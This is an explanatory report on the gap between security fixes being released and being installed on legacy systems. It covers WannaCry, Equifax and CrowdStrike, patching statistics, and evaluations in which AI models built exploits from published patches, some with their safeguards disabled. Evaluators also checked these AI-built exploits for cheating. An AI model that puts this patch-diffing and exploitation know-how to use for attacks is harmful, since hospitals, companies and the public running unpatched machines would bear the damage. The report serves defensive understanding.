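# Slow rollout of security fixes across legacy systems, and what AI changes

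## What the deployment gap is and why old systems stay exposed

The deployment gap, which some writers call the patch gap, is the time between a security fix becoming public and that fix running on a given machine. The term also covers the machines that stay vulnerable until then. The gap may last a few days on a laptop that updates itself, but it can last for years on a hospital scanner or a controller in a water treatment plant. On some machines it never closes, because the maker no longer issues fixes. A legacy system is one that is still in use but hard to update because of its age, design, certification or lost support.

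Attackers have used the deployment gap for decades, but they can now do so faster. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that an AI model built working attacks from published fixes within hours, a job that used to take specialists weeks. Installing fixes still requires test machines, maintenance windows and permission.

### The life of a flaw

A flaw starts as a mistake in a program's code or design. The maker ships the mistake with every copy, often for years before anyone notices, so it can spread through much of the product's installed base (all copies in use, of any age or version). If the person who finds the flaw tells the maker, the flaw receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The maker writes a fix, or patch, that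 replaces the faulty part of the program, and releases it with a notice of what was wrong.

Once a fix is released, the people who run the machines have to learn that it exists, find out which machines need it, check that it breaks nothing, install it and often restart. Each machine keeps the flaw until someone installs the fix or scraps the machine. After end of support, the date when the maker stops issuing fixes, people keep finding flaws in the old version, but nobody repairs them.

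An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw to do something the system should forbid, such as running an attacker's program. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. Once the flaw is publicly known and the maker has fixed it, it is an N-day on every machine that still lacks the fix. Time to exploit is the number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the flaw, and it is negative when the attack came first.

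Xiao and colleagues consider N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the fix itself reveals where the flaw was. An attacker can compare the program before and after the update, a technique known as patch diffing, and work back from the changes to the flaw. Makers cannot easily avoid this, since they have to release the updated program publicly to protect anyone. Each release therefore increases the risk to machines that have not installed it.

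### One exploit, many machines

An exploit has to be written only once, and it then works, with some adjustment for versions and settings, on every copy of the software that still has the flaw. Defenders, however, need two hundred thousand installations to fix two hundred thousand vulnerable machines, and the decisions lie with thousands of separate owners who may not know they are running the product.

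A second imbalance is in finding flaws. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, while the defender has to look for all of them. They also cite a more hopeful result from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), that a fixed system contains a finite number of flaws, so a defender who invests enough can in principle find every one. That result does little for an organisation that has not installed fixes the maker has already released. Automatic updates do help there, because the maker pushes each fix once and the defence gets roughly the same economy of scale as the attack, but much of the installed base does not update automatically.

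### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment for their return. It was also a worm, so it copied itself from machine to machine without human help. It exploited CVE-2017-0144, a flaw in Server Message Block (SMB), the part of Windows that lets computers share files. The dates below come from an FBI affidavit published by the US Department of Justice and from the official UK inquiry, the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

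| Date in 2017 | Days after the fix | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 0 | Microsoft releases a fix for the versions of Windows it still supports |
| 17 March | 3 | NHS Digital, the English health service's IT body, asks hospitals to install it |
| 15 April | 32 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes an exploit for the flaw |
| 28 April | 45 | NHS Digital asks again |
| 9 May | 56 | RiskSense, a security company, publishes code for testing whether the exploit works on a system |
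| 12 May | 59 | WannaCry starts to spread |

Two days after the attack, Microsoft complained in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) that the exploit had been stolen from the US National Security Agency. Nobody therefore had to reverse-engineer Microsoft's fix, and the flaw was a zero-day for the agency before it became an N-day for everyone else. The 59 days were the time someone took to build a leaked exploit into a worm. The final step may have been much shorter, because the security company BAE Systems concluded that WannaCry's makers had probably copied part of the RiskSense code, which was three days old at the time of the attack.

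The affidavit also contains something close to a controlled comparison. Versions of WannaCry nearly identical to the one of 12 May, except in how they spread, had been circulating since February 2017. They could spread only with stolen passwords and on networks the attackers had already entered, and they hit few victims. The May version used the SMB exploit instead. From each infected computer it searched the local network for others with the flaw, then tried random addresses across the internet. Within a day it had infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to a count by the European police agency Europol cited in *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), a review by England's chief information officer for health and social care. The National Audit Office put the number at more than 200,000, and the White House, which blamed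 North Korea for the attack, later put it at more than 300,000, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017). Renault and Nissan halted production at some of their plants.

The National Health Service (NHS) was the WannaCry worm's best-documented victim, though not its intended target. The National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not infected but still lost services, some because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 general practices. Five hospitals diverted ambulances. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,494. At least 139 patients had an urgent appointment for suspected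 cancer cancelled. The worm reached 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the stock, not counting devices that staff unplugged to protect them.

Estimates of WannaCry's cost are rough. Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, put the worldwide loss at $4 billion, while other groups expected hundreds of millions, according to CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017). By August, about 330 victims had paid the attackers a little over $140,000. For the NHS, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimated £92 million: £19 million in lost care and £73 million in IT work, nearly all of it after the attack. The department had collected no systematic data and relied on assumptions, including that the attack disrupted 1% of care for a week. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective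 impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, used hospital records instead. At the infected trusts, they found 6% fewer admissions, about 13,500 cancelled outpatient appointments and £5.9 million of lost activity. They found no rise in deaths in emergency departments, though they call mortality a crude measure of harm. Their figure leaves out general practice and IT repairs, so it does not contradict the department's.

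WannaCry stopped spreading partly because of luck. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, was on a week's holiday when he obtained a sample and saw it trying to reach a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address to track infections, as he routinely did with addresses used by malicious programs. It turned out that WannaCry shut itself down whenever that address answered. In his account, MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Hutchins explains the check as a clumsy attempt to detect researchers' test environments. He warned at the time that the attackers could delete the check and start again, and urged owners to patch their systems as quickly as possible.

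Smart found that none of the 80 NHS trusts affected by WannaCry had installed the update as advised. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had fixed in March. NHS Digital could advise trusts but not compel them, and the health department had no formal way of knowing whether they had acted. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Yet by the evening of Sunday 14 May, two days into the emergency, 3,486 general practices had applied the patches. Staff worked through the weekend to do this, so the pace was not normal, but it suggests that patching of ordinary office computers had been delayed more by a lack of attention than by a lack of labour. The National Audit Office also found that trusts would have avoided infection, patched or not, if they had managed their internet-facing firewalls properly. Security staff use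 the term "compensating control" for a measure like this, which protects an unfixed system from outside.

### Four groups of installed systems

The NHS computers did not all stay open for the same reason. What separates them, and installed systems generally, is who is in a position to put a fix on the machine:

- (a) The maker updates the system automatically, as with web browsers, phones and most home computers.
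- (b) The owner's own IT staff install the fix. This is the usual arrangement for office computers and servers.
- (c) Nobody may install the fix until a vendor, a regulator or a planned shutdown allows it. Many medical devices belong here, and so does much operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical processes in power, water and factories.
- (d) No fix ever arrives, because support has ended or because the weakness is in the design and an ordinary patch cannot remove it.

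The WannaCry attack involved all four groups. Computers with Windows Update switched on, in group (a), had the March fix and were safe. The Windows 7 machines in the infected NHS trusts belonged to group (b). MRI scanners with Windows XP built in belonged to group (c), since vendors managed them and trusts could not apply updates themselves. The National Audit Office was told that support from those vendors was often poor. Desktop computers on Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped releasing fixes, were in group (d). About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran XP, partly because some applications would not work without it. Microsoft did issue an emergency fix for XP after the attack had begun, so a maker can still choose to fix systems in group (d), but owners can hardly rely on this.

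The groups classify machines by their setting more than by product. The same copy of Windows may update itself in a home, wait for the IT department in an office and wait for the manufacturer inside a scanner. A machine moves into group (d) when its support ends, even if nobody has changed it. Automatic updates still leave a gap. Xiao and colleagues found that fixes for Firefox, which updates itself, were visible in its public source code for a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11.

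### Where AI could widen the gap

An attacker who starts from a published fix has to locate the flaw, write the exploit, find machines that still have the flaw, deliver the attack and avoid detection. On the defending side, the maker has to write and release the fix, and owners have to test it, get permission, install it and restart. The effect of AI on the gap depends on whether it speeds up attackers more than defenders, and in which of the four groups. AI writes and tests software well, so it may help both sides with those steps, but it cannot give a hospital a spare scanner or bring forward a power station's annual shutdown.

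The groups also differ in what has protected them so far. In groups (a) and (b) it was largely time, because an owner who patched within a few weeks usually finished before a working exploit was in wide use. An exploit that takes hours to develop removes that margin. In group (d) and much of group (c), attackers have never been short of time, since the flaws will still be there next year. Those machines have depended on isolation and on there being more open targets than skilled people to attack them. Murphy and Stone make this argument about "trailing-edge" organisations, which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. Many of them have assumed, often correctly, that they were not worth an attacker's effort. If AI makes each additional attack take little effort, that assumption fails even if exploits take as long to develop as before.

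In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), Hutchins argues that fast attacks are not new, since the worms of 2017 already spread without human involvement, and that the defences that stop even the fastest attacks don't require AI. WannaCry supports both points. It spread around the world in a day, but an installed update or a closed firewall port was enough to keep it out. The owners of the infected computers had 59 days to do either before the attack.

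## How fast AI turns a published fix into a working exploit

### What a fix gives away

Comparing a program before and after a fix helps attackers find the flaw, because the fix usually changes only a small part of the program. If the new version checks the length of an incoming message before copying it and the old version did not, an overlong message will probably trigger the flaw in the old version. Without a fix to study, an attacker has to search the whole program for a mistake that may not be there.

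How much work it takes to turn a fix into an exploit depends on what the maker publishes. Open-source projects such as Firefox develop in public, so anyone can read a change as the programmers wrote it, often before users hear of the flaw. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a paper on generating exploits from fixes, collected the public fixes for 26,803 CVE entries. In 97.1% of cases the fix was in the project's public code before the CVE entry appeared, and the median gap was 18 days.

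Makers of closed-source software such as Windows release only compiled programs, the instructions that the computer runs. Compilation discards names, comments and much of the structure, so an analyst needs special tools to work out what the code does. This is slower than reading source code, but it works. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues showed that the old and fixed versions of a program are sometimes enough to generate an exploit automatically. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) and other recent work build on that result.

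Finding a flaw is usually easier than exploiting it. An input that triggers the flaw, called a proof of concept, often only crashes the program. To turn a crash into an exploit, the attacker has to control what the program does next and get past the protections built into browsers and operating systems. Few people can do this. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

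### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested. They ran six of these models on fixes from early 2026 and gave each model three attempts at every flaw.

The Firefox part covered 18 fixes to the engine that runs JavaScript on web pages. The model worked on an isolated computer without internet access. The researchers gave it the changed lines of code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They withheld Mozilla's description of the flaw, the finder's example of it, and the developers' test for it. An automatic checker ran the model's attack on both copies. A crash counted only if the old copy crashed and the fixed one did not. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach,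 and only on the old copy.

The Windows part covered 21 flaws from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. All were in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The model received the compiled code from before and after each fix, an automatically generated comparison of the two, and Microsoft's short public notice. It could try its attacks on a running copy of Windows. All 21 flaws allowed someone with an ordinary account to take full control of the machine, so the checker ran each attack from an ordinary account on a fresh machine and tested whether it gained the highest privileges. A second AI model reviewed the attacks and reran them to rule out cheating.

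Claude Mythos Preview was Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the best of the public models in the test.

| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crashes, out of 18 flaws | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: crashes, out of 21 flaws | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: full control of the machine | 8 | 0 |

Public models were nearly as good as Mythos Preview at triggering flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. In a separate run of 50 attempts per Firefox flaw, it triggered seven of the 18 flaws on all 50 attempts, while Opus 4.8 did so for one.

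Anthropic's Mythos produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. If someone had started it when Mozilla added the first of those fixes to its public code, the exploit would have existed 18 days before Mozilla released the fix to users in Firefox 148. The eight Windows exploits cost about $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

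The Windows results also cast doubt on a common way of deciding which fixes can wait. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and had rated 14 of the 21 as "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and for one of the "unlikely" flaws it wrote an exploit that took full control. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft calibrates its ratings to what human researchers can do.

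### Limits of the Anthropic test

Anthropic turned its safeguards off for the test, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what the public could get them to do. Mythos Preview was also not generally available. An attacker with unrestricted use of the best public Claude model would have had two Firefox exploits and no Windows ones.

The exploits were also only parts of full attacks. The researchers ran Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own. In a real browser, an attacker who takes over the engine normally controls one confined process and needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. The Windows flaws were all local, meaning the attacker must already be running a program on the machine, so none of them could have driven a worm like WannaCry, which got in over the network. Real attackers do combine such parts, but they need several at once and must still carry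 out the rest of the attack.

The reported times somewhat understate how long it takes to build an exploit. For each flaw, the researchers counted only the fastest of three attempts, and they did not count about two hours of preparatory analysis of the Windows files. Someone with a single attempt would take longer and fail more often. But even if the true times were several times longer, the work would take days, and an organisation that installs fixes monthly would be no better off.

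### Results from other tests and newer models

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between Mythos Preview and other models on tests designed by outside researchers. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, consists of 41 fixed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives the fix and a copy of the engine that still has the flaw. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one did on two flaws when run with its maker's own supporting software.

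That lead lasted only months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench later in 2026, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's published figures. Because the test could no longer distinguish between the strongest models, OpenAI rebuilt it with flaws from the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on the new version. Some of the difference may be due to memorization, since exploits for older V8 flaws are public and could be in the training data. The 39.0% score is therefore the better guide to how Astra would perform when a new fix comes out.

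None of these results shows how much the fix itself contributed, since a model might have found the flaw without it. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *CyberBinGym*. For each of 100 real flaws from 53 open-source projects, they gave AI agents two compiled programs, one with the flaw and one with the fix, but no source code or description. The agent had to trigger the flaw, then break into a separate machine running the old version and retrieve a secret. The researchers read the logs of successful attempts to exclude cheating.

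OpenAI's GPT-5.6 triggered 88 of the 100 flaws and broke in on 20. Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and broke in on 6, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 triggered 64 and never broke in. GPT-5.6 took about two hours and $28 per task, which is roughly $140 per successful exploit with the failures included. Wijayadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 on 20 of the tasks without the fixed version. It broke in on 10% of them, compared with 25% when it had both versions, and triggered 55% of the flaws, compared with 90%. The exploit rates represent only two and five successes, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the logs also suggest that having the fix helped. In 17 of 26 successful attempts across all models, the difference between the two versions led the agent to the flaw it exploited, and in seven others it influenced the search less directly. Sometimes the agent judged the fixed flaw too weak to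 be useful and looked for another one in the old version.

Common compiler options that make memory errors harder to exploit still help. When Wijayadi and colleagues used them to rebuild the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had broken into, the model succeeded on only two. They caution that chance variation and technical failures account for some of the drop. Software built many years ago may lack these protections, so the results without them could be more representative of legacy systems.

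*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, compared GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's newer, stronger GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6, and 39% on hard tasks, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any task in the top "elite" category.

### The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test

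The tests described so far cover one step of an attack. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published results on much of the rest. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrator control over the company's research systems with no passwords and no instructions beyond the goal. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

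GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models did their own security research on the machines in the range, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. They did not work from published fixes, because they had no internet access and could not fetch a new fix to compare with the old version.

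Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no human or AI defenders were watching it or responding.
- A mistake in a router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the stage of breaking in from outside.
- One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
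- The systems carried fixes only up to a date before September 2026.

Other conditions point the other way. The network was small and new, without the old equipment and real users that most organisations have in plenty. AISI considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and expects better supporting software or larger budgets to improve them. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

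How soon ordinary attackers have this ability depends largely on safeguards and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with the maker's safeguards removed. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to talk its models out of their restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Haigh puts open-weight models four to six months behind the leading models and expects some comparable to Astra during 2027. That date is an extrapolation, because AISI measured the lag on models released before the large jumps of spring 2026 and cautioned that the figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

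### Time to exploit

Mandiant publishes the best-known measure of attackers' speed outside the laboratory. Its series usually starts at 63 days for 2018. Mandiant reported an average of five days for 2023, and its annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), estimates a mean of minus 7 days, meaning that attacks started on average a week before the fix came out. These figures do not show that owners can no longer patch in time, or that AI caused the change. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

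The mean covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and it combines zero-days with N-days. For example, if attackers exploited five flaws 30 days before the fix and five others 16 days after it, the mean would be minus 7 days, though no attack came a week before a fix. If attackers became twice as fast with the N-days and struck on day 8, the mean would fall to minus 11, and an owner who installs every fix within ten days would no longer be safe from those five attacks. The mean would also fall to minus 11 if attackers instead used the zero-days eight days earlier, but nothing would change for the owner, since faster patching cannot stop an attack that comes before the fix. An owner therefore cannot tell from a falling mean whether attackers have become faster with N-days or are using zero-days earlier.

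Of the 138 exploited flaws behind the 2023 figure, 97 were zero-days, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*. They work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre and argue for reporting zero-days separately from the other flaws, using the median for each group.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also show how weak the underlying dates can be. They looked for public evidence on 3,758 flaws with signs of exploitation and found a dated fix for only 590. For 2,401 flaws, the earliest date of exploitation was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. One such catalogue, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, listed 287 flaws on its first day in 2021, many of which attackers had been using for years. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt, 40% of the dates were wrong because one data feed had recorded the publication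 of exploit code as an attack. Mandiant draws on its own investigations, but its analysts also noted that the date of the first attack is rarely public and that their estimates are therefore conservative.

### How many flaws attackers ever use

In *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation*, Garrity (2025) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, counted 159 flaws for which evidence of attacks first became public in early 2025. For 28.3% of them, the evidence appeared less than a day after the CVE entry. The figure is often quoted as the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit within 24 hours of disclosure, which omits that it covers only flaws with evidence of attacks. Garrity's list of findings states it correctly, but the introduction refers loosely to "28.3% of vulnerabilities". The Hacker News (2025) repeated the loose version, though it added that the number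 came to 45 flaws.

The figure is a share of a small sample of exploited flaws. The timing starts from the publication of the CVE entry, which may not be when the fix came out. VulnCheck's later reports describe the same category as exploitation "on or before" the day of publication, so it includes zero-days. The table shows the full distribution from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), with the categories beyond one year combined.

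| From CVE entry to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 254 (29%) | 114 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Entry not yet published | 2 | 2 |
| All exploited flaws | 884 | 495 |

In both periods, evidence of exploitation for about three in five exploited flaws came more than a month after publication, when an owner who patched routinely could have been safe. The second row is where an effect of AI on N-days would appear, and its share rose from 9% to 15%. Faster exploitation of published fixes would produce such a rise, but so could other causes. A third of the flaws in the 2026 list were in systems for managing websites, many of them in small WordPress add-ons, and a change in who reports such flaws would also change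 the numbers.

Most disclosed flaws are never recorded as exploited. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) puts the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 at 1.4% of the CVE entries published in that period. The ratio has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023 because CVE entries have increased much faster than known attacks. It compares two different sets of flaws, since many of the newly exploited ones are years old. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data give a cruder figure for the whole history of the catalogue, with 3,690 exploited flaws out of 418,263, or 0.9%. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* puts the share at about 6%. Differences in what counts as evidence of an attack probably explain most of that spread.

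These shares are low partly because many flaws are hard to exploit and few attackers have had the skills. If working exploits become as easy to obtain as they were for Mythos Preview in the Windows test, owners can no longer assume that only one or two flaws in a hundred will ever matter to them. Through June 2026, this change had barely shown up in counts of known attacks. Garrity found that attackers had exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025. CIO Dive, citing VulnCheck's data, reported that AI was already producing a lot of supposed exploit code in 2025, but that much of it did not work.

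## How long organisations take to install fixes

### The owner's steps

After a maker releases a fix, an IT department has several jobs to do before the whole organisation is protected. Copying the new files onto a machine is among the quickest. The usual steps are:

1. Learning of the fix. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on a set day each month, but a small maker may only post a notice on its website. Staff won't look for that notice if they don't know the organisation uses the product.
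2. Finding the affected machines. This requires an up-to-date inventory, which many organisations lack. It is hardest when the flaw is in a library, a component that programmers build into other software, because libraries rarely appear in a list of installed programs.
3. Testing. Staff try the fix on a few machines and check that important applications still work. Old custom applications slow this step down, since there may be no spare copy to test on and nobody left who knows how the application should behave.
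4. Getting approval and a change window. The department that relies on a server has to accept an interruption, and many organisations allow changes only at set times, such as one weekend a month. A fix that misses one window waits for the next.
5. Rolling out in stages. Staff install the fix on a small group of machines, wait for problems, and then widen the group. The waiting is deliberate.
6. Restarting. Many fixes have no effect until the program or the computer restarts. Office workers postpone restarts, and restarting a server interrupts everyone who uses it.
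7. Checking. Some installations fail, and machines that were switched off during the rollout miss it. Staff have to scan again to find them.

In a 2022 paper, Nesara Dissanayake and colleagues studied 132 delayed patching tasks over four years in two healthcare organisations. Coordination among the people involved was the most prominent cause of delay, and most delays arose during deployment.

The time to install a fix also depends on the type of machine. Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws, measured fix times on its customers' machines in *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). The median was consistently under 14 days for office computers and similar devices, because most organisations already distribute fixes to them automatically. Medians for servers and network equipment ran to months, including 125 days for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software and 232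 days for one in IOS XE, the system that runs many Cisco routers and switches.

### The forgotten machine at Equifax

At Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, the process failed at learning, finding and checking. On 7 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, free software that developers use to build websites, announced a serious flaw and a fix. Two days later Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 people, telling them to install the fix within 48 hours. According to a US Senate subcommittee investigation, the mailing list did not include the developer who knew that Equifax's consumer dispute portal used Struts. The developer's manager received the email but did not forward it.

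On 15 March the security team scanned for vulnerable copies of Struts and found none. A House committee later reported that the scan had not covered the folder where the portal kept its copy. The portal belonged to a legacy system with origins in the 1970s.

Attackers broke in through the portal on 13 May, 67 days after the announcement, and stayed until the end of July. They took personal data on about 148 million people. Equifax's device for inspecting the portal's traffic had not worked for 19 months because a security certificate had expired. Staff noticed the attack as soon as they renewed the certificate.

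Equifax's deadline for installing fixes was far shorter than the time most organisations take, but a deadline doesn't get a machine fixed if nobody knows it is affected. A company that fixes 999 of 1,000 vulnerable machines in two days will score very well on most patching statistics, yet attackers can still steal all its data through the remaining machine.

### Why waiting can be sensible

Installing an update immediately risks an outage if the update is faulty. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Falcon, a program that watches for attacks from inside the Windows kernel. The update, a file describing attack behaviour to look for, required 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon therefore tried to read invalid memory, and Windows crashed.

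CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but roughly 30 times as many as WannaCry infected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many of the computers crashed again whenever they started, so they could not download the correction. Staff had to start them one by one in a recovery mode and delete the file. Six days later, CrowdStrike said that 97% of its Windows installations were running again.

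The file contained detection rules rather than a fix, but it reached customers the same way an automatic security fix does. Cautious customers had set Falcon to run one or two versions behind the newest, but that setting did not apply to these files. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release. It has since introduced staged releases for such files.

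In 2002, Steve Beattie and colleagues studied whether to install security fixes early or wait. The risk of installing a faulty fix falls with time, as other users report problems, while the risk of attack rises. Using data from that time, they found that the best times to install a fix were about 10 and 30 days after its release. Exploits that take only hours to write make waiting riskier, so the best time to patch an exposed machine is probably earlier now than it was in 2002.

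Attackers never use most flaws, so delaying a fix usually does no harm. Managers also risk more blame for installing a fix than for delaying it, because everyone knows who approved a fix that breaks the payroll system, while most delays are not followed by an attack. A cautious manager can therefore have a good reason for each delay and still leave the organisation badly exposed after hundreds of them.

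### Verizon's figures for 2025

The most quoted statistics on patching come from the US telecoms company Verizon, which collects breach data from many security firms and public bodies. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. The report's patching figures cover flaws that attackers are known to have used, as listed in the KEV catalog, so organisations had more reason than usual to fix them quickly. CISA sets deadlines for US federal agencies to fix these flaws, but most other organisations can set their own.

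CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports Verizon's data on more than 13,000 organisations. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the KEV flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to fix, up from 11.

The rise from 32 to 43 days may be overstated. GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors attack traffic, summarised the previous year's report and gave 32 days as the median for edge devices only, meaning firewalls and other equipment between an organisation's network and the internet. It gave 38 days for all KEV flaws. A passage from that report quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also ties the 32 days to edge devices. If GreyNoise's numbers are right, the like-for-like increase was five days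 instead of eleven. The fall from 38% to 26% does not have this problem, because GreyNoise gives 38% as the share for all KEV flaws and 54% for edge devices.

The figures also provide little evidence about AI because, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out, they predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. They are best read as a baseline for how organisations patched before attackers and researchers had the models of 2026.

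### Qualys's survival curves

Verizon drew partly on records from Qualys, which published a longer analysis of its own. Each record in Qualys's data is an instance, meaning one flaw on one machine, so 500 computers that lack the same fix count as 500 instances.

Qualys presents the result as a survival curve, which shows the share of instances still unfixed at each point after CISA listed the flaw. The method comes from medicine, where researchers track how many patients in a group are still alive after each interval. The curve includes machines that nobody ever fixes, which an ordinary average would leave out. The years in the table end on 31 October.

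| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |
| Still open 7 days after listing | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 days | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Patching improved until 2024 and then fell back to roughly its 2023 level. The first column is a poor baseline, since CISA had only just started the catalog. In 2025, 9% of instances, or about 47 million, were still unpatched after a year, and that share had fallen by only 0.7 percentage points over the last 84 days. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Qualys could not follow flaws listed late in the period for a full year.

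Qualys attributes the longest delays to critical systems, unclear ownership, legacy architecture, restricted change windows and too little automation, but gives no figures for how much each contributes. Scanners can detect that a machine lacks a fix, but usually not why.

Product type accounts for some of the variation. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), from another company that sells flaw-finding software, grouped KEV flaws by product. Development tools had the largest share of unfixed machines, followed by software for running virtual machines and tools for managing computers remotely. In nearly every category, more than half remained unfixed. Qualys's figure of 9% is much lower, but the two companies calculate their figures differently. Tenable reports averages by category, so a rare product can count as much as Windows. Qualys counts instances, so products found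 on millions of office computers dominate its total.

### How nine days and 43 days fit together

Qualys also reports that the median time from detecting an instance to closing it was nine days in both 2024 and 2025. This isn't directly comparable with Verizon's 43 days. Qualys timed each machine separately, while Verizon timed each flaw until an organisation had dealt with it everywhere, so Verizon's figure depends on the slowest machine.

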